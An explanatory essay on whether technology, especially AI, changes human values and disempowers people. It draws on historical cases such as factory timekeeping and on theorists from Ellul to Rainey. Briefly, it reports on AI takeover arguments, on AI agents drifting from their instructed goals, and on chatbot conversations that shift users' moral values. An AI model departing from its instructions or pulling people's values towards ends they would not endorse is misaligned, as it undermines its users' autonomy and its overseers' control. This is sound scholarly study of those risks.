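# Value drift and human disempowerment as technology reshapes human bodies, behaviour and goals

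## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Value drift is a change in what people care about that nobody chose and that the people who held the earlier values would not endorse. Human disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Some philosophers, biologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers connect the two. They argue that advanced technology, especially AI, could gradually change human bodies, thinking, behaviour and goals in ways that serve the technological system, until people no longer control their own future. "Technological system" here means the interdependent system of machines, software, and the firms, institutions and people that run them. The argument does not depend on machines suddenly seizing power, the scenario that writers on AI risk have discussed most.

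The argument needs three claims, each of which can be true while the next is false. The influence claim is that technology changes people. The direction claim is that these changes favour the technological system. The loss claim is that people end up worse off, or with less control, as a result.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot shifted participants' moral judgements for 14 days. The researchers designed one condition to make judgements stricter and another to make them more lenient. Because they chose the direction of the shift, the result is not evidence of a general pull towards whatever suits the system.

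A change can also suit the system and do people little harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, gives the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars and gain GPS. They have changed their habits and now depend on satellites and whoever runs them. Sharma and colleagues still do not count this as disempowerment, because nobody needs celestial navigation to see the world accurately or act on their values.

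### Clock time and factory discipline

The spread of clock time through English industry is an older and calmer case. *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967), by the historian E. P. Thompson, first describes a world in which the task, rather than the clock, set the hours of most work. Weavers, cutlers and potters alternated between idleness and intense work, and many trades kept "Saint Monday", an unofficial day off that often ran into Tuesday. In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, the men spent much of the early week drinking. The whole workforce, including children, then worked fourteen and sometimes sixteen hours a day from Wednesday to Saturday.

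Employers had attacked such habits long before. At the Crowley Iron Works, around 1700, the owner wrote a code of more than 100,000 words to govern his workers. A monitor kept a time-sheet for each day labourer, to the minute, and only the monitor's clock counted. The working day came to thirteen and a half hours after deductions for taverns, smoking, singing and reading the news. Moralists and schools also promoted constant work. In 1770 William Temple proposed a plan to change what people wanted as well as what they did. Poor children would be sent to workhouses at age four and employed for at least twelve hours a day, so that the rising generation would come to find constant work "agreeable and entertaining".

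The influence claim holds here, at least for behaviour. Thompson thought that workers had also internalised the new discipline. He conceded that nobody can quantify the time-sense of a million workers, and he doubted that the change was ever complete.

The direction claim, that the change favoured the technological system, holds if that system includes the machines' owners, but the case is much weaker if it includes only the machines. Machinery that many people work at once requires them to turn up together. But Crowley's time-sheets came about seventy years before the same discipline reached the cotton mills, and Thompson rejected the idea that technology determined the change through a neutral process. He described employers who used measured time to get more labour out of people.

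Factory timekeeping left humans in control, though some had far more control than others. One witness recalled a mill where the master confiscated a man's watch because he had told the others the time. But workers learned to use the clock themselves. In Thompson's account, the first generation of factory workers learned the importance of time from their masters, the second formed committees to campaign for a ten-hour day, and the third struck for overtime pay. One old potter even credited machinery, and the habits of calculation it taught, with the growth of the northern co-operative societies. Whether workers lost something else worth keeping is a separate question. Thompson declined to rank the two ways of life, but he insisted that values "stand to be lost as well as gained".

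Later scholars have revised this history, including Glennie and Thrift in *Reworking E.P. Thompson's 'Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism'* (1996) and Birth in *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time* (2022). Birth argues that Thompson's account is incomplete, partly because Thompson misunderstood how pre-industrial societies reckoned time. The example requires only that working people came to live by the clock and kept fighting over their institutions.

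### What a system's "own ends" can mean

The direction claim presupposes that a technological system has ends for people to serve. Writers mean at least three different things by this and sometimes switch between them.

An AI system has a goal in the most demanding sense, a represented goal, when it contains some model of an outcome and picks actions because they would bring that outcome about. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales calls such systems goal-driven and notes that designers might build them deliberately or the structure might emerge in training. Having a represented goal requires intelligence, since the system has to work out what its actions would lead to, and it amounts to intent in a thin sense. It doesn't require consciousness or hostility, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue at length in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Some philosophers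 deny that software can have even thin goals, because they think a system must "give a damn" about something, which requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales takes this objection seriously but doubts that it is decisive, because future systems might meet the requirement and weaker forms of goal-direction might be worrying enough.

A built-in target is less than this. A firm may set software to increase some quantity, such as the time that users spend on a service, and the software then adjusts what it shows and keeps whatever raises the number. The software need not have any concept of time, users or the firm. The intent behind the target belongs to the people who chose it, and they may not want to change anybody's character. The process can still move towards altering users' tastes if doing so raises the number.

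The last sense is a selected function, which requires neither intelligence nor intent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) treats ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they benefit the people who adopt them, others because they exploit psychological weaknesses. Suppose that firms that hand decisions to software outcompete firms that do not. Handing over decisions then becomes normal, and its function is to help firms survive, just as a heart's function is to pump blood. This can happen without any manager aiming for a world with less human judgement. Identifying a selected function requires evidence that the practice persists *because of* the effect in question. Without that evidence, calling the effect a function only restates that the practice has lasted.

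Only Crowley, not his ironworks, had goals. Time-sheets may also have had a selected function, if the works that used them undersold those that did not, but Thompson's evidence is mostly about what masters intended. The familiar reply that machines do not want anything therefore answers claims about represented goals, but not claims about built-in targets or selected functions.

### Changes in values and goals

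Value change is any lasting change, good or bad, in what a person or society cares about. "Values" here means the deeper principles that guide a person's judgements across many situations, rather than momentary preferences. Sharma and colleagues use the word this way, following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

Value drift, as defined above, is a narrower category: a change in values that nobody chooses and that those who held the earlier values would not endorse. In one example from *Who's in Charge?*, someone who thinks a forest matters talks to an AI assistant about a plan to clear it, and comes away believing that economic needs should override environmental protection. This is ordinary value change if good arguments persuaded them, but it is a small case of value drift if the conversation pressured them into the new view without their noticing, they would have rejected that view beforehand,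 and the change lasts.

The condition about endorsement is awkward because many moral changes in history fail it, and disapproval by earlier generations doesn't by itself show that a change was a loss. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Similarly, a cutler who kept Saint Monday, the custom of taking Mondays off, would probably have disapproved of a grandson who measured his time in paid hours, so the shift to clock time may count as value drift.

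The same phrase has an unrelated technical use that doesn't involve human values. Language models, the kind of AI that produces text, can play characters, and *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses "value drift" to mean a shift in the values such a character expresses over a series of conversations.

Goal drift is the gradual departure of a person, institution or AI system from the goal it started with or was given. For example, a person might take a job to support their painting and end up caring mainly about promotion, or a charity founded to end a disease might come to work mainly to fund itself. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language models that act as agents, defines goal drift as the tendency to deviate over time from the goal in the original instructions. It singles out "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent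 objective. Measurements so far are mixed. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but they often drifted when they continued from the records of weaker agents that had already drifted.

Goal drift in a machine and value drift in people can occur separately. Software that keeps to its goal of maximising viewing time may change its viewers' values considerably, while an AI agent can drift from its instructions without changing anyone's values.

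### Kinds of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. It is relative when people stay well off but have less influence, for instance because AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions in a booming economy. It is absolute when people can no longer secure basic needs, even in a rich economy. Relative disempowerment is harder to see, since the usual measures of prosperity may all be good.

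Bales sorts disempowerment by the kind of power at stake. Power *over* people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do. It does not always disempower them. For example, a basketball coach can set the training regime with the team's consent and for the team's good. Bales calls power over people domination when it is illegitimate. Power *to* do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions, above all for building a flourishing life. Bales calls the loss of this power incapacitation. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation.

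People do not necessarily become less powerful when AI systems become more powerful. Domination requires someone to be dominated, but one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients become healthy. To show that AI would disempower people, one has to show that the systems would dominate them, or would take or use resources in ways that deprive them. The kinds of disempowerment can also occur separately. Bales imagines humans who keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Those humans would not be incapacitated, but they would have no say in most of what happened.

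In a note, Bales adds a further form of power, taken from the political theorist Steven Lukes, which is the power to shape other people's preferences and beliefs to fit one's own interests. Bales does not class this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. Value drift and disempowerment overlap here, because people could keep their votes, money and freedom of action but use all of them as the system requires.

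Any measure of disempowerment therefore has to settle whose values it uses. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical treatment of a person who takes advice from an AI system, fixes on the person's initial values. In simplified notation its index is

*D* = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(with adviser)],

where *V*(alone) is what the person could have attained at the start without the adviser, *V*(with adviser) is the worth of how the person actually goes on, E marks the expected value, and the initial values score both terms. If the index used the person's current values, somebody whose wants had shrunk to fit the available options could come out as fully empowered. The price is that a considered change of mind can register as a loss too. The model also allows for a person whose goals never change but who can secure less and less of what they want, so disempowerment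 does not depend on value drift at all.

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a particular situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not match their values. This definition concerns what actually happens, whereas Bales's power to act is a capacity. Someone who lets an AI assistant draft a letter that misstates their view is disempowered in that instance, even though they could have written the letter themselves. Delegating a task is therefore not enough to disempower a person, and the same holds for humanity as a whole. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both their influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it, so delegation that people can still revoke does not qualify.

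Alignment is the degree to which a system does what its intended beneficiaries want. Most writers apply the word to AI, but Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to economies, states and cultures. Calling a system aligned, in their sense, does not mean that it is just. Value drift makes alignment hard to judge because a system can become better aligned either by changing what it does for people or by changing people until they want what it does. A survey showing that users are satisfied would not show which had happened.

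### Where the positions part

Writers have taken five positions on the argument. Some philosophers of technology hold that people who depend on a technical system come to adapt their own goals to it. A second view, from evolutionary biology, is that humans and AI could become so interdependent that natural selection acts on the combination and favours human traits that suit it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once economies, states and cultures no longer need human work and thought, they will stop serving people. Other writers disagree with all three and expect the people who own and use AI to keep control of it, even if those people are few. The fifth position is that new values, or even rule by AI, would not necessarily be a loss.

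They disagree about whether systems that learn what people want also change those wants, and about how much change researchers have found in human minds and bodies. They also disagree about whether people would notice a change for the worse if it had already altered the values they judge it by, and whether people could still reverse it.

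## The view that technology adapts people to its own needs

An early version of this view appears in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in an invented country. The novel includes a treatise called "The Book of the Machines", which grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article Butler published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The treatise's fictional author argues that although machines survive only by serving people, the same pressure works on people. Those who build better machines prosper, those who neglect them suffer, and humanity would die out within weeks if all machines and all knowledge of them disappeared. He adds that people think and feel as they do because of how machines have changed them. The treatise persuades the Erewhonians to destroy most of their machines, and a civil war follows that is said to halve the population. Butler also invented a rival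 author, who holds that machines are merely extra limbs.

Several twentieth-century writers made the argument seriously. They agree that people come to fit their technology but disagree about why. Some attribute it to the search for efficiency, others to the size of technical systems or competition between them.

### Ellul on efficiency

In *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean much more than machinery. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026), a study of Ellul's thought, explains it as the whole body of methods people use to get the greatest efficiency in any field. Bureaucracy, advertising and teaching methods are techniques, as are assembly lines.

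Ellul's argument begins with what he calls automatism in the choice between methods. He thinks that once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, nothing remains to decide, just as nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. The person in charge seems to choose, but a machine could do the same job.

Efficient methods then drive out other methods. People who prefer traditional or personal methods lose to competitors who use efficient ones. Propaganda was one of his examples. He thought education, culture and religion were useless against it, and only more propaganda could counter it. People can therefore keep up with technique only by adopting it, and so give up the freedom to choose anything else.

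Each technique also makes others possible or necessary. The internal-combustion engine led to the car and the submarine. Cars then brought congestion and pollution, which required further techniques to manage. Operational research began as a set of mathematical methods for military decisions and soon spread to other decisions. This growth needs no overall plan and little individual genius, because thousands of people each contribute small improvements. Ellul pointed out that researchers in several countries had reached almost the same stage of atomic research by 1939, which he took as a sign that discoveries depend more on accumulated conditions than on particular discoverers.

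People then have to adapt to the result. Ellul called schooling, advertising, propaganda and mass entertainment "human techniques". In Elwell's summary, these techniques fit people's wants and expectations to the system, and entertainment compensates for dull work well enough that people can keep doing it. Ellul knew that families and communities had always shaped character too, but he thought their influence was spontaneous and light, whereas human techniques are calculated and precise.

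This argument is most vulnerable in its comparison with 4 and 3, because methods, unlike numbers, usually have no single order. One operation may save more patients while another causes less pain or costs less, and somebody has to decide how much each of these matters. Ellul's own examples include industrialists who tried to break up large plants after concentrating them, and managers who gave up some output per worker to get steadier production. He saw both as the same search for the best method, judged from another point of view. But choosing the point of view means choosing an end, and Ellul said that kind of choice had disappeared.

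Ellul also predicted, wrongly, that technique would crush capitalism because capitalism held it back. He pointed to capitalist firms that sometimes bought patents on new machines to keep the machines out of use. But capitalist economies survived, while the Soviet Union, whose defenders claimed to give technique free play, dissolved in 1991.

Elwell reports that when workers in repetitive jobs said they were satisfied, Ellul took this to mean that they had adapted by becoming numb, though he allowed for exceptions. He may well have been right about many of them. But if we take complaints as evidence that the system harms people, and contentment as evidence that it has already changed them, no survey of workers could count against his view.

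### Winner on reverse adaptation

The American political theorist Langdon Winner drew on Ellul but made a more limited claim. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he accepts that people design every technology for some purpose and that they go on desiring, thinking and deciding at every stage. But he argues that their relation to technology can become quite unlike the ordinary use of a tool, in which a person first decides on an end and then looks for a means.

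Winner uses "reverse adaptation" to mean "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". One of his examples is the American college entrance test, which colleges wanted as a measure of education, but which schools changed their teaching to match. A test marked by computer can record only what a student can express by filling in squares with a pencil over four hours. Many final-year students spent much of their time practising for it. Teachers told the testing organisation that if its basic programme did not require writing, schools would not value writing and teachers would not ask for it.

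The test's later history partly supports him. The College Board, which runs it, added a compulsory essay in 2005, made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021. So people noticed the distortion and could change the test. But the essay introduced another distortion. Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that markers tended to give longer essays higher scores, which gave students a reason to write more.

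Winner extends the idea to large organisations, which he treats as systems of equipment and people. Such a system depends on suppliers, customers and governments it does not control, and it can reduce the risk this creates by bringing them under its influence. Winner describes firms that control their markets and industries that dominate their own regulators. Other organisations look for a new mission when they have completed the old one. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, flights to other planets and colonies in space. Winner thought the basic argument each time was that the United States should not break up the organisation. He also mentions electricity companies that advertised power-hungry luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

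Winner accepts that the resulting wants are real. Someone who says they must have an automatic garage-door opener does want one, but the want depends partly on the firms that meet it. Winner concedes that human wants have always depended on what a society had to offer, though he argues that firms now stimulate them far more deliberately than anyone did in earlier periods.

Winner says that reverse adaptation is not universal, but hypothesizes that it is becoming more important. He suggests checking how much of the US federal budget or consumer spending fits his picture rather than the usual one, but does not do this himself. His examples show that reverse adaptation happens, but not how common it is.

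He also rejects as untenable Ellul's conclusion that everything ends up under one central, technically minded state. This matters for the claim that changes in people favour the system, because NASA, the electricity companies and the College Board each wanted different things from the public. Changes that suit each of them may conflict, and need not add up to a change that suits technology as a whole.

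### Haff on people as parts

The geologist Peter Haff does treat technology as one whole. He calls it the technosphere, the global network of people and technological artefacts. Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, describes it as autonomous and says that nobody designed it, yet he also attributes agency to it. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, had earlier summarised how it behaves in six rules:

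1. *Inaccessibility.* The large components of the technosphere cannot act directly on the individual people inside them.
2. *Impotence.* Most people cannot significantly affect how large technological systems behave.
3. *Control.* A person cannot control a system that is capable of more kinds of behaviour than the person is.
4. *Reciprocation.* A person can interact directly only with systems of roughly their own size.
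5. *Performance.* Most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running.
6. *Provision.* The technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and function.

An electricity grid illustrates the first four. A householder encounters it only through small things such as a socket, a bill or a visiting engineer. She can switch off a lamp but cannot redirect the grid. It can also go wrong in more ways than she could respond to.

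Taken literally, the rule of control is too strong. A driver controls a car without following everything that happens in the engine, because only a few of the car's behaviours matter to her. The rule of impotence applies to most people, so a president or the head of a large company could still have considerable influence. These rules are therefore compatible with power concentration, where a few people keep control.

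Performance and provision together describe how people and the technosphere depend on each other. The technosphere cannot run without people's work, so it has to keep most of them alive and able to work. This gives some protection against absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure basic needs. The protection does not cover everyone, and it does not extend to people's values. It would also weaken if machines could do the work, a possibility discussed under the view about people who are no longer needed.

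Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) objects that Haff makes human labour and its products look like a natural metabolism, which takes the politics out of them and hides certain kinds of violence, especially those connected with waste. For instance, saying that the technosphere needs energy leaves out which companies and governments decided to supply it and who lives beside the waste.

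### Kaczynski on competition

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician and convicted murderer, tried to explain why the process would continue even if nobody wanted it to. The political theorist Sean Fleming, in *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism* (2022), traces his main ideas to Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Kaczynski set out his argument about competition in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). The conclusion about human nature comes from an essay of 1995. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

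1. A self-propagating system is anything that tends to promote its own survival and growth, such as a firm, a state or a political movement. These systems compete for power and resources.
2. In the short term, competition favours systems that pursue immediate power and disregard distant consequences.
3. Fast transport and communication let the winners operate across the world, so few places stay outside the competition.
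4. People as they are now limit what such systems can do, because they tire, resist and become unhappy. Technology keeps adding ways to alter them, such as drugs, propaganda and eventually genetic engineering.
5. Systems that alter people to suit their own operation will therefore displace systems that do not, and human nature will change to fit.

Kaczynski illustrates the second premise with rival kingdoms in a forest. The kingdoms that clear the most land can feed more people and raise bigger armies, so they eliminate the kingdoms that spare the trees. The loss of the forest may later bring disaster to the kingdoms that remain.

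The argument does not need machines to have intentions, since altering people would be a selected function, a practice that spreads because it helps the organisations that adopt it. But a claim about selection needs enough competitors, differences between them that last, and enough rounds for those differences to matter. Firms may meet these conditions, because many fail and the survivors copy one another. States are few and seldom disappear, and Kaczynski himself expects power to end up with a small number of worldwide systems, among which selection would have little to work on. (Whether natural selection could act on humans and AI joined together is a separate, biological question.)

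The second premise also leaves out agreements that restrain all competitors at once. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so a manufacturer that stopped making them did not simply lose sales to a rival that continued. However, substitutes were becoming available, which made this restraint easier than giving up a major source of military or economic power would be.

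Kaczynski's argument is weakest where it concludes that technology will change human nature. That conclusion depends on altering people being easier than redesigning the work to suit them, which employers also do, or replacing them with machines. Kaczynski gives reasons to expect pressure on people, but doesn't measure how often organisations respond by changing people rather than something else.

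### Whether people can choose their technology

Sociologists of technology deny that efficiency or competition alone determines which designs succeed. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle as an example. Young athletic men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because riding it took skill and nerve, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. These groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for, and therefore about what would count as a better one. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not regard as a problem, but they adopted it after it proved faster on the track. The modern bicycle succeeded when enough groups agreed that it solved their problems, and there was no measure of efficiency beforehand that could have identified it as the best design.

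This is a good answer to Ellul's automatism but a weaker one to Winner, who is concerned with what happens after a technology is established. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), Winner complained that such studies explain where technologies come from but neglect what they then do to people. He added that researchers who follow the groups whose opinions shaped a design can miss people who never had a say. For example, someone who grows up in a city built around cars had no part in the decisions that made a car necessary there.

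The philosopher Andrew Feenberg takes a position between the two camps. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism* he places Ellul among the "substantive" theorists, who think that technology is not neutral and that people's tools shape their way of life. Feenberg agrees that technology is not neutral, but he thinks designs carry the values of whoever influenced them, so a wider public could bring in different values and get different technology.

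One of his cases, from *Subversive Rationalization* (1992), is the American steamboat. Regulation was first proposed in 1816 but came into force only in 1852, although everyone could see the danger. In those 36 years, exploding boilers and similar accidents killed or injured more than 5,000 people. Passengers kept buying tickets, and the owners took this to mean that people accepted the risk. Then the law required thicker boiler walls and safety valves, and accidents fell sharply. Politics had changed the standard by which engineers judged efficiency, since a cheap boiler that was likely to burst no longer counted as properly made.

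The Amish, a Christian group in North America, go further and decide together which technologies to allow. Donald Kraybill describes their reasoning in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), a study of the settlement in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Members may not own cars but may pay others to drive them. The churches banned telephones from the home early in the twentieth century and later accepted shared ones in small sheds outside. They refuse electricity from the public grid, but many of their workshops run on compressed air. They mainly ask whether a tool would weaken the community, for example by replacing visits between neighbours. This is close to the opposite of reverse adaptation, because they change their tools to protect their goals.

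The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies the Amish, estimated their population at about 400,000 in 2024, more than double the number in 2000. Ellul wrote that a group cannot withstand the pressures around it unless it uses technique. The Amish do use some techniques, but they choose them on grounds other than efficiency.

The Amish choice to limit technology has disadvantages, and it depends on people who choose differently. Amish farmers compete for expensive land with neighbours who use modern machinery. In the larger settlements, many households have left farming for carpentry or small businesses, where customers expect to reach them by phone. Children normally leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14, which closes off most professions. They are allowed to leave then because the US Supreme Court granted an exemption in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The Amish are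 also pacifists who live in a country that defends itself with advanced weapons.

A whole state would find it harder to do the same. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japan, which had made and used firearms on a large scale in the sixteenth century, largely abandoned them during two centuries of peace and near-isolation. Later historians think Perrin exaggerated the extent of this, and in any case Japan rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853. Defenders of the view can therefore accept that small groups have a choice and still argue that this freedom shrinks as rivals become more dangerous, but they cannot say, as Ellul did, that choice has already gone.

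### Influence, direction and loss

The cases these writers use to support the influence claim, that technology changes people, do not depend on their larger theories. For example, students did prepare for what the test measured. The critics do not deny such effects, and without them there would be little reason for the democratic design Feenberg argues for.

Winner also gives good evidence for a modest version of the direction claim, that organisations sometimes reshape what people want to suit themselves. In his cases it is clear which organisation benefits. It is an assumption that this adds up to a general movement in favour of the technological system. Ellul bases it on a single scale of efficiency that does not exist, and Kaczynski on a selection process that he does not measure. Haff's rules cover what people cannot do within the technosphere, but not whether people's values are moving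 in a particular direction.

The claim that people lose something by adapting to technology rests almost entirely on these writers' own values. Ellul prized freedom and spontaneity and saw work as an expression of life. Kaczynski believed that people need to struggle for goals that matter to their survival. Winner says he is not arguing that reverse adaptation is inherently wrong. A reader who does not already care about slow reading or unassisted writing could accept everything Winner shows about speed-reading courses and multiple-choice tests without regretting any of it.

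## The view that natural selection could come to act on humans and AI together

Kaczynski expected competition between organisations to change the people inside them. Some evolutionary biologists have considered a closer union, in which people and AI systems would become parts of a single unit that natural selection acts on. They compare this to several earlier transitions in the history of life. Genes that once copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes. Two microbes combined to form the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. Single-celled organisms gave rise to many-celled ones, and some solitary insects evolved to live in colonies.

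Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions in individuality. In each case, units that once reproduced alone became parts of a larger whole and lost much of their independence. A skin cell, for instance, normally divides only when the body needs it for growth or repair, and a cell that escapes these limits may start a cancer.

### What makes something an evolutionary individual

An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. The biologist Paul Rainey (2023) uses honeybee colonies as an example in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Colonies differ from one another, some leave more daughter colonies than others, and daughter colonies resemble the parent colony because they descend from a single queen. Natural selection can therefore act on whole colonies as well as on single bees.

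All three conditions have to hold together. The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, shows why:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

In the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, *S* is the average difference in some trait between the parents that reproduce and the whole population. *h*² is the share of this difference that reappears in the offspring, and *R* is the resulting change in one generation. Breeders use the equation for crops and livestock, but similar reasoning applies to pairs made up of a person and an AI assistant. Suppose that pairs whose assistant gives good medical advice raise more children. If every child gets the same new assistant, whatever the parents used, the share passed on is zero, and the pairs do not evolve better assistants, however much the advice helped.

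A new collective usually lacks these properties, so biologists have to explain where they come from. Rainey proposes "scaffolding", in which the surroundings supply them. He imagines a pond where cells can reach oxygen only by growing around reeds at the surface. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat. The reeds stand apart, so the mats remain separate and can differ. When a mat collapses, a cell from another mat may settle on the empty reed and start a new mat like the one it came from. Selection now acts on mats, even though the cells have no built-in ability to form a larger organism.

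Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters put equal amounts of both into 60 small wells, where the mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and started two new ones from each of the others, using about 100 cells for each new community. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, the mixture survived.

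So selection on whole communities can outweigh competition inside them. But here the experimenters kept the communities apart, chose what counted as success and moved the cells. Rainey expects that the strains would evolve ways of staying together without such help if selection continued. Mathematical models support this, but the experiment did not show it.

### Rainey and Hochberg's proposal

Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, applied the theory to AI in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They imagine an AI system that spreads throughout society, advises people and learns from them. It does not reproduce, but it may change its own code in response to what happens around it. Economic competition could help it spread without anyone designing the whole arrangement.

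If people and AI came to depend on each other, they could start to function as one evolutionary individual. AI would coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while humans would provide the bodies, energy and means of reproduction. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what the two biologists see as early signs of this. AI already influences whom people meet as partners, which careers they enter and what education they can get. People train AI, which then affects their behaviour, and they increasingly rely on it to remember and decide things.

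These signs support the claim that technology changes people, but they are weak evidence of a transition, because people also depend on roads, writing and antibiotics without forming an evolutionary individual with them.

### Three routes to a human–AI individual

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out more precisely what else a transition would require. He calls a transition "autogenic" when a line of organisms produces the component that later joins it in a new individual. AI would be such a component, since humans made it. He gives transmissible cancers as evidence that organisms can produce new evolving lineages from within. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, some tumour cells have spread from animal to animal and continued to evolve long after the first animal died. These cancers remained harmful to their hosts and did not form a larger individual with them.

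One route to a human–AI individual starts with lasting AI systems that change the conditions under which people reproduce. Such a system has no offspring, but its developers retrain and update it, so improvements accumulate. Rainey thinks that today's large language models broadly fit this description. To show that these models were changing human evolution, researchers would have to find that some ways of using AI led people to have more surviving children, and that a tendency to use it in those ways ran in families. Rainey reports neither finding. He considers an extreme case in which institutions allow people to reproduce only in combination with particular AI systems. No country has such a rule, and even with one, the transition to a human–AI individual would only be close, because the combination itself would still not reproduce.

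A different route begins with AI systems that reproduce, vary and evolve in their own right. They could then form partnerships with people, as separate microbes once did with each other. Researchers have long studied programs that copy themselves and evolve, so part of this route exists in experiments. But no one has observed people whose reproductive success rises and falls with that of a particular AI lineage. Rainey expects conflicts of interest on this route, and a stable partnership would need some way to control them, such as punishing or leaving a partner that cheats. He also accepts that it is hard to say what counts as reproduction when people design the systems.

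Rainey considers inheritance from parent to child the clearest candidate for how natural selection could come to act on humans and AI together. In his 2023 paper he imagined a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and copy its contents to a device for each child. The AI would not have to enter anyone's body or genes. A child would receive the parents' genes along with AI that had adapted to the parents, so the human and AI would have parents and offspring as a unit. He suggested that copying from one parent might work better than copying from both, because copies inherited from two parents can conflict. He also worried that states or religious groups could tamper with the contents to promote their own aims.

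Researchers could recognise natural selection acting on humans and AI together if children's AI systems resembled their parents' systems more than other people's, and if the differences affected how many children people had over several generations. Only parts of this exist today. Parents hand down phones, apps and subscriptions, as Rainey points out, but a shared subscription usually gives a child the same AI model that many other families use, and the company may replace it several times before the child grows up. An assistant that kept a family's records for decades would come closer to meeting these conditions, if its advice differed from what other families received.

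Rainey anticipates the objection that hammers also change the people who use them, and that their designs also evolve. He replies that AI learns from its users and responds to them immediately, so people and AI could become dependent on each other much faster. This is a good reason to expect faster change, but heredity would still be missing. Children learn language from their parents and cannot do without it, yet Rainey counts language among the human creations that changed our evolution without forming a new individual with us.

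In 2023 he called a transition involving humans and AI "imminently realizable". In the 2026 paper he calls the analysis of human–AI relations speculative, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that he does not predict a transition. The statements are compatible, because a government could in principle impose his inheritance rule quickly, which shows that the transition is possible but not that it will happen.

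### Firms that reproduce

Rainey's business example does not need a law about children. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. Thore Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, explains that training people and transferring an organisation's structure take a lot of resources. AI could make this easier. Rainey's argument runs as follows:

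1. A firm stores its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in AI software.
2. Someone copies the software to a new setting, where the new firm recruits other people to work with it.
3. The new firm resembles the old one because it has inherited the software.
4. Competition favours the combinations of people and software that most reliably produce further firms like themselves.
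5. Firms choose, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the software's routines.

This account gives a more precise mechanism than Kaczynski did for the claim that changes in people favour the technological system, because it specifies what firms pass on. Researchers could test it by tracing which new firms started from copied software, then checking whether these resembled their parent firms and whether the inherited differences affected their success. Schönfeldt calls his results preliminary, and they come from theoretical analysis rather than from such a test.

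The last step would cause value drift only if compliance at work affected what people cared about more generally. A warehouse worker can follow a program's instructions all day and still dislike them. Hiring and dismissal would not change human heredity by themselves either, since an applicant the firm rejects may have as many children as the one it employs.

A firm that reproduces also differs from one that grows. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, criticises attempts to treat human societies as evolutionary individuals. He distinguishes three ways one unit can do better than another: lasting longer, growing larger and leaving more offspring. Like the biologist Daniel McShea, he argues that only selection through reproduction builds the complex adaptations of a new individual, and that societies mostly persist or grow. Rainey agrees about societies, and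 compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of the United Kingdom.

Nejad Kourki does not discuss AI, but a company that opens a hundred branches under the same management has mainly grown. The branches would have to vary and found new branches that inherited their differences before selection could act on them as Rainey describes. Owners may have little reason to allow this, because they can keep more control and profit by running the branches themselves. If they send every branch the same software update, they also remove much of the variation that selection needs.

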